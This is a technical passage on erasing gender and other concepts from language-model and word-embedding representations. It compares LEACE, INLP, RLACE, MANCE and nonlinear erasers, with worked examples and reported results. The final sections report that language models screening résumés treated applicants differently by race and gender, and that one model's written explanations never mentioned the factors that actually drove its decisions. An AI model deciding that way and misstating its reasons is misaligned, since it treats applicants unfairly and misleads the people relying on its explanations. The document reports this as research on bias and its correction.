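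All these measures need a control, because any edit that discards information can change distances. *LEACE* compared its eraser with the removal of a random subspace that had the same number of dimensions. But the gender direction usually accounts for more of the variation than a random direction does, so this control is usually a smaller edit. A stricter control removes random directions until the average squared movement matches the eraser's. If LEACE removes 2% of the total variance from 768-dimensional vectors, the control needs to remove about 15 random directions, which would typically bring the members of a pair only 1% closer. Haghighatkhah and colleagues added random projections to their single mean projection and reproduced several apparent advantages of INLP, so those advantages had nothing to do with gender.

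### Why high cosine similarity is not enough

Researchers often compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A value close to 1 does not prove that gender is gone, as the following four vectors show.

| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| He is a surgeon | (10, 3, 0.1) |
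| She is a surgeon | (10, 3, −0.1) |
| He is a nurse | (10, −3, −0.1) |
| She is a nurse | (10, −3, 0.1) |

Both groups have a mean of (10, 0, 0), so the vectors are linearly guarded. For the two surgeons, cosine similarity is

(100 + 9 − 0.01) / (100 + 9 + 0.01) = 0.9998,

and it is the same for the two nurses. Each pair is 0.2 apart, while the nearest unrelated sentence is 6 away, so the distance ratio is only 0.03 and partner retrieval is perfect. Yet multiplying the second coordinate by the third gives 0.3 for both "he" sentences and −0.3 for both "she" sentences. A nonlinear probe can therefore identify gender every time.

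Cosine similarity gives little weight to small coordinates, but a probe can multiply them by any number. Whether it can detect gender depends on the size of the gender difference relative to the other variation in that coordinate, not the length of the vector. The large first coordinate, which is the same for every sentence, also makes unrelated texts look alike. "He is a surgeon" and "he is a nurse" have a cosine similarity of 0.83. Subtracting the overall mean first would lower this to −1 but leave the two surgeon sentences at 0.998.

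### A combined protocol

Group tests and pair tests can fail in different ways, so a thorough evaluation runs both on texts that weren't used to fit the eraser.

1. Divide the texts into one part for fitting the eraser, one for training probes, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Keep both members of a pair in the same part, along with any other texts made from the same biography or template.
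2. Train linear and nonlinear probes on ordinary erased texts, including kinds that the eraser did not train against. Report accuracy, predictive information and description length, as well as conditional AUROC within each profession.
3. Check that the probes work. They should find gender before erasure, and they should also find a small artificial difference added to the erased vectors.
4. On matched pairs, measure the distance ratio, partner retrieval and relative shrinkage before and after erasure, and run the order test after it. Report the spread as well as the average, since a few pairs may stay far apart. With 1,000 test pairs, order-test accuracy between about 47% and 53% is compatible with guessing.
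5. Repeat the pair tests after a random edit of equal size, and on pairs made in a different way, such as by swapping names instead of pronouns.

The combination of results then suggests what the eraser has done.

| Probes on ordinary texts | Order test | Distance ratio | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At chance | At chance | Near 0 | The pairs nearly coincide, and the probes find no other sign of gender |
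| At chance | At chance | Still large | The groups match, but changing the gender still moves the vector |
| At chance | Above chance | Any | Gender leaves a consistent trace within pairs, which other variation hides in a single vector |
| Above chance | At chance | Near 0 | The swapped words no longer matter, but profession or other details still reveal gender |
| Above chance | Above chance | Near 0 | A small difference within pairs is still readable, as in the cosine example |
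| Above chance | Above chance | Still large | Erasure has removed neither the readable information nor the distance |

If the random edit lowers the distance ratio as much as the eraser does, the improvement isn't specific to gender. If the representations in a pair are nearly the same when the pronouns change but not when the names change, the eraser has removed the effect of the pronouns but left other signs of gender.

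## What does erasure do to the rest of the space?

Removing one well-chosen direction can hide gender from linear probes while leaving most neighbours in place and lowering a profession classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Hiding gender from nonlinear probes has usually damaged the rest of the space far more, though results from *MANCE* suggest that some of this damage is avoidable.

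### Dimensions, distances, angles and neighbours

Suppose a network represents people by three numbers, for gender, surgery and poetry, and an orthogonal projection removes the first.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Male poet | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Female surgeon | (−2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

The space loses a dimension. All the points on a line parallel to the gender axis end up at the same point, so anything else the network encoded along that axis disappears too. One dimension out of 768 is usually a small loss, but some erasers remove hundreds of dimensions.

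An orthogonal projection can shorten a distance but never lengthen it. If two vectors differ by *d*, and *u* is a vector of length one along the removed direction, then

new distance² = old distance² − (*u*·*d*)².

The distance between the two surgeons falls from 4 to 0, while the two men stay 1.41 apart because their gender coordinates are equal. Each projection shortens a distance by at most the difference between the two vectors' components along the removed direction. When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, they used this relation to bound the damage it could do.

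Erasure can change the angle between two vectors without changing the distance between them. The cosine similarity of the two men falls from 0.8 to 0, because gender was all their vectors had in common. For the two surgeons, it rises from −0.6 to 1. Erasure also changes the male surgeon's nearest neighbour from the male poet to the female surgeon. Anyone erasing gender would want that change, so a count of changed neighbours includes intended effects as well as damage.

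Erasure can also put vectors where no natural input would be. In the example, every gender coordinate is 2 or −2 before the projection and 0 afterwards. Ravfogel and colleagues made this effect visible in 2022 by erasing attributes from the raw pixels of small grey photographs of faces. Erasing whether someone wore glasses added something like sunglasses to every face, and erasing smiles blurred the area around the mouth. Linear classifiers could then predict the erased attribute barely better than chance, but the edited pictures were no longer ordinary photographs.

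### Orthogonal and oblique projection

LEACE uses an oblique projection to keep the average squared movement as small as possible. But unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique one can lengthen a difference. For the earlier doctors and nurses, LEACE maps (*g*, *t*) to (0, *t* − 0.6*g*). It turns a difference of (−0.6, 1), which has length 1.17, into (0, 1.36), which is about 1.17 times as long. This is the most that any difference in this example can stretch.

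In general, the longest possible stretch under two-group LEACE is

1 / cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between *δ*, the direction in which LEACE moves vectors, and Σ⁻¹*δ*, the direction along which it measures how far to move them. The angle is 31° in the example. At 60° the longest stretch would be a factor of 2, and at 80° nearly 6. Large angles are possible when the vectors vary much more in some directions than in others.

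On average, though, LEACE brings vectors closer together. The covariance matrix of the erased vectors is

Σ − *δδ*ᵀ / (*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*),

so the data don't vary more in any direction than they did before. In the example, the average squared distance between two randomly chosen people falls from 4 to 1.28 under LEACE and to 0.94 under an orthogonal projection along *δ*. The average covers all inputs, so it does not rule out stretching within matched pairs.

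*LEACE* provides evidence that the choice of projection matters in real networks. It erased part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models, once with LEACE and once with SAL, an earlier method that removes the same kind of direction with an orthogonal projection. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model needed 0.69 bits to predict each byte of text before erasure, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL. Guessing tokens from their overall frequency takes only 2.90 bits. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the figure at 0.69. Both methods linearly guard the concept, so the extra loss under SAL was not necessary to erase it. SAL's orthogonal projection may not be the only reason for the difference, because SAL also lacks the step that restores the overall mean.

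### INLP, mean projection and RLACE

INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict gender and projects out the direction of its weights, *w*. With standard training, each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the rounds together are equivalent to a single orthogonal projection that removes all these directions.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain why INLP needs so many rounds. INLP often uses a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends mainly on the few points nearest to it. The resulting *w* rarely points in the same direction as *δ*, the difference between the group means. Removing *w* leaves the part of *δ* perpendicular to *w*, so the means still differ and the next classifier can use that difference.

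Mean projection, the alternative that Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose, projects out *δ* itself, which makes the group means equal in one step. With more than two groups, it needs one direction fewer than the number of groups. A few extreme points can pull a mean away from most of its group, so a linear classifier may still label most points correctly even though the means are equal. They also propose using the Tukey median, a central point that resists outliers, but computing it takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions.

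RLACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, trains a projection against a probe. The user chooses how many directions the projection removes. Training then alternates between small updates to the probe that improve its gender predictions and small updates to the projection that make them worse. Exact projections are hard to search over because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore lets the matrix scale a direction by any factor between 0 and 1 during training. The matrices it learned were close to true projections.

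Ravfogel and colleagues compared RLACE with INLP on BERT vectors of the Bias in Bios biographies, after reducing the vectors to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender would give 53.5% accuracy.

| Eraser | Directions removed | Gender accuracy (linear) | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
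| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

INLP had to remove about 100 directions to hide gender, and profession accuracy fell by 7.2 points. RLACE hid gender by removing one direction, and accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The number of directions explains only part of this difference, since removing 100 with RLACE lowered accuracy by just 1.9 points. The directions INLP removed must have mattered more for profession, as one would expect if its probes use profession to predict gender.

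The harm from erasure also depends on the network. In a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise professions, removing 100 directions with INLP lowered profession accuracy only from 85.1% to 85.0%. Fine-tuning may have made profession prominent enough in the representation to survive the removal.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found a smaller advantage for mean projection on the biographies. Mean projection removed the difference between men's and women's means within each of the 28 professions, while INLP ran for 300 rounds. Profession accuracy with BERT vectors was 75.2% after mean projection and 74.7% after INLP. Some professions have few biographies, so part of each of the 28 differences may be noise or reflect something other than gender.

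### Which words keep their neighbours?

The side effects of erasure are easier to see in word vectors. In the GloVe experiment mentioned earlier, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 12 to 14 rounds of INLP.

They then looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words and 22 given names, after one mean projection and after the 35 rounds of INLP used in the original experiment.

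| Neighbours that changed | Mean projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random words (120 neighbours) | 8 (7%) | 43 (36%) |
| Given names (66 neighbours) | 24 (36%) | 56 (85%) |

Most of INLP's changes to random words look harmless. The nearest words to "lawyers" were still "attorneys", "lawyer" and "attorney", and "couches" and "loveseat" replaced "sitting" and "bed" among the nearest words to "couch". INLP changed names more drastically. The nearest word to "Robert" changed from "Richard" to "Pattinson", and the nearest word to "Sophia" changed from "Anna" to "Hagia". After INLP, the vectors reflected which words appear next to a name more than the fact that it is a name.

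Erasing gender should change a name's neighbours somewhat, since men's names are close to one another partly because of gender. But a good eraser would still place a given name near other given names, of either gender. After mean projection, 14 of the 24 new neighbours were given names, five of them of the other gender. After INLP, 46 of the 56 new neighbours were not ordinary names.

### The random-projection control

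INLP seemed to improve GloVe vectors on one test, SimLex-999, which measures how well the cosine similarities of word pairs correlate with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues found this surprising because a projection can only discard information. They suggested that many words have a large gender component that plays no part in human judgements of similarity, but they did not test this.

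Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single mean projection raised the score only to 0.385. Under INLP, most of the gain came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when a linear classifier could hardly detect gender any more. They therefore replaced some or all of the INLP rounds with projections along random directions, with higher-variance directions more likely to be chosen, and repeated each test 500 times.

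| Projections | SimLex-999 correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| 35 random | 0.447 |
| 1 mean projection, then 34 random | 0.478 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random | 0.486 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |

Random projections alone produced 64% of INLP's gain, so most of the improvement came from removing dimensions rather than gender. It is less clear why this helps, but the random choice favoured directions in which words vary most, and some of those may have little to do with meaning.

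Gender still seems to play a small part. Adding one mean projection before the random ones raised the average from 0.447 to 0.478, and INLP's score was outside the 95% interval for random projections alone. Gender also seems to play a part in tests that measure how strongly men's and women's names associate with stereotyped topics. Random projections alone made those associations slightly stronger in most cases, but random projections after one mean projection weakened them about as much as INLP did. Once gender was removed, the extra rounds of INLP did little that random projections could not do.

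### The cost of nonlinear erasers

Nonlinear erasers have to make whole distributions match, so they usually bend the space rather than flatten it. Saillenfest compared three of them in 2026. MUtE reshapes men's and women's vectors into a common bell curve, while FaRM and KRaM train neural networks to spread each group out. For GloVe vectors, Saillenfest measured how many of each word's closest 1% of neighbours remained and how well cosine similarity matched human ratings on WordSim-353, a test similar to SimLex-999. For BERT vectors of the biographies, Saillenfest measured how accurately a classifier predicted professions and the gap between how often it recognised men's and women's true professions.

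| Eraser | Close neighbours kept | Match with human ratings | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.70 | 80.0% | 0.164 |
| MUtE | 19% | 0.71 | 70.2% | 0.091 |
| FaRM | 13% | 0.53 | 55.4% | 0.082 |
| KRaM | 10% | 0.33 | 51.2% | 0.056 |

A random rearrangement of the words would keep about 1% of neighbours, so all three erasers preserve some local structure, but even MUtE loses four fifths of the neighbours. Its score on human ratings of word similarity is still slightly better than the original space's. An unchanged score on such a test is weak evidence that the space is intact, because the test measures things like whether "cup" is closer to "mug" than to "car", which can stay true while hundreds of other words around them move.

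KRaM has the smallest gender gap and the lowest profession accuracy. These results may be connected, because the fewer people's professions a classifier recognises, the less its results can differ between men and women. If it recognised none, the gap would be zero.

Saillenfest, who developed MUtE, reimplemented FaRM and KRaM for this comparison, so they might do better with other settings. The ranking reversed on a dataset of tweets, where the task was to recognise sentiment after erasing whether a tweet was in African American or Standard American English. Sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 73.3% with FaRM, 73.1% with KRaM and 71.0% with MUtE. So FaRM and KRaM don't always remove the information a classifier needs. Their large losses on the biographies may be related to how closely gender and profession are linked there, or to the larger number of labels.

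### MANCE

*MANCE*, a paper from July 2026, proposes that erasers do needless harm when they move vectors to places where natural inputs never produce them. It assumes that natural representations lie near a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like the two-dimensional surface of a globe in three-dimensional space. The Manifold Constraint Hypothesis is that if two edits have the same effect on the target concept, the one that stays on this surface will preserve other concepts better.

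Nobody knows the shape of the surface, so MANCE estimates a small flat patch of it around each vector. MANCE takes four steps in each round.

1. Use a small neural network that predicts gender to find the gradient at the vector, the direction of movement that changes the prediction fastest.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited representations, and work out the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
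3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, with more weight on the directions of greater variation.
4. Move the vector along the result, by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

If the local directions are *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, the neighbours' spread along them is *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on, and *u* is the gradient scaled to length one, the third step gives

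*σ*₁(*v*₁·*u*)*v*₁ + *σ*₂(*v*₂·*u*)*v*₂ + …

For example, suppose the neighbours spread 10 units from east to west but only 0.1 from north to south, and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives (6, 0.08), so the vector moves almost due east although the gradient pointed more north than east. MANCE runs for up to 60 rounds and retrains the gender classifier every eight rounds, because a new classifier may find gender signals that remain after the easiest one is removed. MANCE++ runs these rounds after LEACE and the two-direction projection described earlier.

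The paper tests these methods in 119 settings. Thirty-nine combine 13 language models with three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 80 use CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs, pairing each of 40 attributes to erase with two sets of control attributes to preserve. Each method had to hide the concept without lowering accuracy on the controls by more than a fixed limit. For gender in biographies, the control was profession. The table gives the number of language settings, out of 39, in which a small neural network scored within half a point of always guessing the more common label.

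| Eraser | Control loss of at most 1 point | Control loss of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 5 | 5 |
| INLP | 7 | 8 |
| Obliviator | 13 | 13 |
| LEACE, then MANCE | 23 | 29 |
| MANCE++ | 19 | 34 |

When accuracy could fall by at most one point, MANCE++ did worse than the simpler combination, because its extra projection alone sometimes lowers accuracy by more than that. Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to hide. MANCE++ hid it in 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy could fall by one point, and in 12 when the limit was five points. Obliviator hid gender in none of the models under either limit. Linear erasure alone was enough to hide sycophancy.

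These counts somewhat favour the iterative methods, because the researchers chose the best round using the test data. But they did the same for INLP and Obliviator, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole difference. MANCE took about eight minutes to erase gender from one model's vectors, compared with four seconds for LEACE, and it has to search for the neighbours of every new input.

### Does staying on the manifold explain the result?

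The main evidence for the hypothesis is a comparison with a version of MANCE++ that follows the full gradient and ignores the manifold. Under the five-point limit, this version hid the concept in 11 of the 39 language settings, compared with 34 for MANCE++. In seven settings, the full-gradient version never stayed within the limit.

The two versions also take steps of different lengths. MANCE multiplies a vector's component along the chosen direction by a factor and subtracts the result from the vector. The larger the component, the smaller the factor, so that no step is too long. The unconstrained version uses the average factor, 29.31, for every vector. For example, if the longest allowed step is 0.5 and two vectors have components of 0.01 and 1, MANCE would use factors of 50 and 0.5 and move both vectors by 0.5. Using the average factor, 25.25, for both would move the first by 0.25 and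 the second by 25.25. If the unconstrained version otherwise uses the same formula, some of its damage may come from steps that are far too long rather than from their direction. Comparing the two versions with equal step lengths would show whether it does.

The hypothesis also has a problem when natural vectors reveal gender almost perfectly, as they do for biographies in BERT. An edited vector that lands where a natural one could be will then look male or female to a probe trained on natural vectors. It can hide the person's gender only if this appearance is unreliable, for instance because the eraser has made many women's vectors look like men's. MANCE avoids the problem by following flat approximations to the surface, which can move a vector into the gap between the male and female groups. Its edits therefore follow natural directions but may not end where a natural vector could be.

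MANCE also has no mechanism for bringing matched pairs together. Two similar texts often have similar neighbours and gradients, so their vectors may move in parallel and stay the same distance apart.

### Damage and unavoidable loss

Profession accuracy can fall after gender is erased for two reasons. The eraser may have damaged the representation by destroying information it could have kept, or it may have removed information about profession that also reveals gender, which is not damage.

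Comparing erasers that hide gender equally well can help separate the loss that erasure requires from avoidable damage. On the BERT vectors, INLP lowered profession accuracy by 7.2 points and RLACE lowered it by 0.3, with the same protection against linear probes. Hiding gender from those probes therefore requires a loss of at most 0.3 points, and the other 6.9 points that INLP lost were avoidable. The same reasoning applies to nonlinear erasure, but the best known nonlinear eraser may be far from the best possible one.

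For complete erasure, we can calculate part of the unavoidable loss in advance. If a vector is independent of gender, any classifier that uses it must answer "doctor" equally often for men and women. Suppose the two genders are equally common, and 80% of men and 20% of women are doctors. Whatever rate the classifier chooses, its error rates for men and women must add up to at least 60%, so its accuracy can't exceed 70%. In general, the ceiling is

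1 − *a*/2,

where *a* is the difference between the share of men and the share of women who are doctors. With more than two professions, *a* is the share of men who would have to change jobs for the men's mix of professions to match the women's. A perfect profession classifier that fell to 70% in this example would not show that the eraser had damaged anything. The ceiling doesn't apply to LEACE, which only makes the group means equal.

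Another approach is to measure attributes unrelated to the concept. The image tests in *MANCE* use the five attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. For "male", the first set includes lipstick and heavy makeup, and the second includes narrow eyes and blurriness. Erasing gender may require removing some information about lipstick, but it shouldn't require changing blurriness. MANCE++ kept the loss on the least correlated attributes within one point for 39 of the 40 erased attributes. On the most correlated, it did so for 19, or 34 with a three-point limit. Obliviator stayed within one point for 15 on the least correlated attributes and 2 on the most correlated. Its failures on unrelated attributes suggest damage, while the drop from 39 to 19 for MANCE++ probably includes some unavoidable loss. Each test used only 300 images, so a one-point difference could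 easily be chance.

The choice of control matters as well, because even the smallest edit may remove what a particular task needs. Holstege and colleagues point out that LEACE keeps a task's covariance with the vectors unchanged if the task's direction is at a right angle to the concept's after whitening. Otherwise LEACE removes some of that covariance, a loss that SPLINCE prevents.

In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues varied the correlation between dialect and sentiment in tweets labelled as happy or sad, half in African American English and half in Standard American English. They changed how many of the happy tweets were in African American English, gave the sad tweets the opposite mix, and trained a new sentiment classifier each time. They then used INLP to erase dialect from each classifier's hidden layer.

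| Happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

Erasing dialect lowered sentiment accuracy by one point when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, and by 17 points at the 80% setting. The classifier had probably been using dialect as a clue, which would explain why its accuracy before erasure rose from 76% to 84% as the correlation grew. Losing that clue accounts for about eight of the 17 points. INLP may have caused the other nine by removing information about sentiment, but the classifier may also have learned less about sentiment because dialect was an easier clue.

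## Does a model treat the two inputs alike after erasure?

Erasing gender can make a language model's average decisions about men and women nearly equal, but no published test appears to show that it also makes the model give the same answer to two inputs that differ only in gender. The best evidence on averages comes from a 2025 hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, who did not report how often the edited models still treated matched résumés differently.

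### From vectors to decisions

A model can treat two erased vectors alike even when they are far apart, and differently even when they are close. Suppose a screening program represents each applicant by two numbers, ignores the first, and selects anyone whose second number is above zero for an interview. Applicants at (−2, 1) and (2, 1) are 4 apart, and both get an interview. Applicants at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1) are 0.2 apart, but only the first gets one.

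If the program's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates with weights *w*, two erased vectors that differ by *d* get scores that differ by *w*·*d*. The scores therefore differ only if *d* lies partly along *w*. The decision changes only if the threshold lies between the two scores, so a remaining difference matters most for borderline applicants.

A language model can represent two groups differently and still treat them about equally. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for expertise by comparing prompts from self-described experts and beginners, then measured how far the representations of job applications extended along it. These distances differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Yet the direction could affect decisions. In one small model, Gemma-2-2B, pushing the representations along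 it raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a similar result for race. In 1,500 pairs of prompts, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B approved both groups at similar rates, while the difference between the groups' representations grew from layer to layer. Steering Qwen along that difference could reverse its decisions. Both papers show why equal outputs are weak evidence of equal representations, though neither tested erasure.

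### Classifiers on frozen embeddings

The simplest case is a classifier that takes embeddings from a frozen network. The classifier receives only the embedding the eraser has edited, so it cannot use the original text to infer gender.

The test of profession classifiers in *LEACE*, described earlier, was of this kind. For each profession, it measured how much more often the classifier recognised women in that job than men (the gap in true positive rates). Erasure lowered the correlation between this gap and the profession's share of women from 0.867 to 0.392. Squaring these correlations shows that the share of women accounted for about 75% of the variation in the gaps before erasure and 15% after.

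The classifier's predictions therefore matched the usual association between gender and profession much less closely, but refitting it to the erased vectors brought back much of the gap. The result also comes from comparing biographies of different men and women, not two versions of the same biography. A classifier could correctly classify 70% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons and still change its prediction for many biographies when "he" becomes "she".

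### Why erasure at one layer may not last

Later layers of a language model can restore gender information after it is erased. The model holds a separate vector for each token, and each layer can copy information between tokens. If an eraser edits only the vector for "surgeon" in "the surgeon finished her shift", the next layer can copy gender back from "her".

Editing every token blocks this route but leaves another, because later layers are nonlinear. Take the earlier doctors and nurses, with *g* for gender and *t* for profession, each +1 or −1. Suppose half of each gender are doctors, and an erased vector contains *t* and the product *g* × *t*. Both coordinates average zero for men and for women, so the vectors are linearly guarded. But a layer that multiplies the two coordinates gets *g* back, since *t* × *t* is always 1. An ordinary network layer can do this, because for two numbers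 *a* and *b* that are each +1 or −1,

*a* × *b* = |*a* + *b*| − 1.

Elazar and colleagues looked for this kind of recovery in BERT. They used INLP to remove part of speech from one layer, ran the remaining layers, and trained new probes on each. When they erased it from one of the first seven layers, probe accuracy in later layers was only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points lower than without erasure. The drop was 16.6 to 46.4 points when they erased it from a higher layer.

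The pattern reversed when Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT. After they erased part of speech at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy. A likely reason for the difference is that a visible word's identity survives erasure, and later layers can work out its part of speech from that. Gender may be similarly easy to recover from a text that contains "she" or "husband", but they did not test this.

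Recovery also makes it harder to find the layer where a model uses a concept. When *LEACE* erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, word prediction changed little until layer 8 and suffered most at layer 11. The paper concludes that the concept's effect is concentrated in layer 11. But erasure at early layers could also have little effect because later layers restore the lost information, and only one layer remains after layer 11 to do this.

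### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced to deal with this problem, erases the concept at every layer.

1. Fit LEACE on the representations entering the first layer.
2. Apply it, and run the edited representations through that layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE on the result, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because an edit at one layer changes the representations in every later layer. Erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may therefore fail to equalise the group means when used together.

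*LEACE* applied scrubbing to part of speech in seven language models. It damaged the largest Pythia model more than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA described earlier. The Pythia model's prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte of text, which is worse than guessing tokens from their overall frequency (2.66). Removing random subspaces of the same size raised the loss only to 0.63. Gender is a much narrower concept than part of speech, so scrubbing it might do less harm. *LEACE* lists narrower concepts and tests of behavior as future work.

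Even if scrubbing succeeded, it would only guarantee that men and women have the same mean representation at the input to each layer, on the data used for fitting. The two inputs in a matched pair can still differ in ways specific to that pair, and this difference can pass through every layer and change the answer. Even the average outputs for men and women can differ, because the last layer processes its input nonlinearly after the final edit.

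### An early experiment with GPT-2

In a small, informal experiment, the effect of erasing gender from GPT-2 depended on which direction was removed. A researcher edited the model between layers 23 and 24 of its 48 layers. The first edit removed the direction of a linear classifier trained to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women, which amounts to one round of INLP. A new classifier still reached 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and GPT-2's choice of words barely changed. Removing one direction found by RLACE lowered accuracy to about 50% and affected the text more. GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" would have been more natural.

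Swapping a sentence's position along the RLACE direction, from the male side to the female side, had the largest effect. Given a prompt about someone called Ezra, the model used "he" in all three continuations before editing, in two of three after removal, and in none after the swap. These samples are far too small to measure anything, but they suggest that other influences still lead the model to write "he" after removal, and that a swap can override them.

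The classifier's direction separated the two groups more cleanly than RLACE's, but the groups were further apart along RLACE's direction. The researcher had first thought that RLACE's direction gave the cleaner separation, because the titles of two plots were swapped. A direction that lets a probe predict gender almost perfectly may therefore still have little effect on the model. The researcher later accepted Haghighatkhah and colleagues' explanation that removing a classifier's direction leaves much of the difference between the group means in place.

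Removing the RLACE direction from a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, impaired its text on every topic, so a strong effect on the output doesn't prove that a direction represents gender well.

### The hiring study

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés for IT jobs, gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman, and asked a language model whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. The more realistic prompts added a description from the careers pages of a company such as Meta or General Motors, and some also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. When the model's decisions differed by race or gender, they consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

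GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all showed these gaps, but outsiders can't edit the representations inside commercial models. Karvonen and Marks therefore tested their edit on four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters.

They found the race and gender directions in a separate set of 116 short scenarios, written by a language model, about decisions such as hiring and lending. At each layer, they averaged the representations of all tokens for each group and subtracted one group's average from the other's. They then divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length one. With *u* as the gender direction and *b* as the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, the edit is

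*v* → *v* − (*u*·*v* − *b*)*u*.

They applied this to every token at every layer, along with the same edit for race. All inputs then have nearly the same position along *u*. (It would be exactly the same if the race and gender directions were at right angles.)

Unlike LEACE, the edit doesn't guarantee equal group means, because dividing by the standard deviations turns *u* away from the difference between the means. For example, if the means differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, *u* points along (2, 1), and the edit leaves a difference of (−0.4, 0.8). The evidence for the edit is its effect on the decisions.

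The gaps in interview rates below are in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions with the Meta description. A positive gap means a higher interview rate for women or Black applicants.

| Model | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | Race gap before | Race gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.8 | 2.4 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.3 | −0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.6 | 0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
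| Gemma-3 27B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 0.5 |

The edit nearly eliminated the race gaps. The gender gaps were smaller to begin with, and about a third of Mistral's remained.

The gaps mentioned earlier, typically below 1 point and never above 2.5, are averages over the four instructions, and some gaps under individual instructions are larger. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction, up from 3.6 before the edit, and men by 3.2 points under another. With 222 applications from each gender, however, 5.4 points is a difference of only 12 interviews, and some of it may be chance.

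In one test, Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on the résumés with a subtler cue, membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown and Emory). Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After it, they favoured those from the predominantly white colleges by 2.1 and 1.0 points respectively. So the edit also reduced the models' response to a college, even though the race direction came from different texts. The college cue is the racial equivalent of "Wellesley" in Emily's biography, but the study did not include a version for gender.

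### What the edit cost

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the edit lowered Gemma-3 12B's score from 73.2% to 69.5% and Gemma-3 27B's by 1.1 points. The other two models' scores dropped by less than half a point. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, average interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

With the realistic prompts, some rates changed much more. Gemma-3 12B's rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Correcting bias can't fully explain these changes, though Karvonen and Marks mainly attribute them to it. Under one instruction, Gemma-3 12B's interview rate before the edit was 43.2% for white applicants and 55.9% for Black applicants. If the edit had only removed this gap, both rates should have ended up between those figures. They rose to 71.6% and 73.0%, so the edit also raised interview rates overall.

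### Equal rates do not mean equal decisions

The hiring study was set up to compare decisions pair by pair. For its significance tests, it used McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs where the two decisions differ. But the results it reports are gaps between groups. If the model interviews only the woman in *n*<sub>w</sub> pairs and only the man in *n*<sub>m</sub> pairs, out of *n* pairs in total, then

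gap = (*n*<sub>w</sub> − *n*<sub>m</sub>) / *n*,

while the share of pairs that it treats differently, or flip rate, is

flip rate = (*n*<sub>w</sub> + *n*<sub>m</sub>) / *n*.

A small gap puts almost no limit on the flip rate. Under one instruction, the edited Mistral model interviewed 81 of the 222 men and 85 of the 222 women, a gap of 1.8 points. It could have treated as few as 4 pairs differently or as many as 166. The true number is probably well below 166, because the two applicants in a pair have the same qualifications, but we can't calculate it from the interview rates.

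Karvonen and Marks examined individual flips in one commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet, without the edit. In a setting where the model favoured women and Black applicants by 10 to 11 points, its decision depended on the applicant's race or gender for 63 résumés, out of at most 120. Each résumé had several versions, so this count isn't directly comparable with the 10 to 11 point gap. None of the model's written explanations for those decisions mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks give no such count for the edited models.

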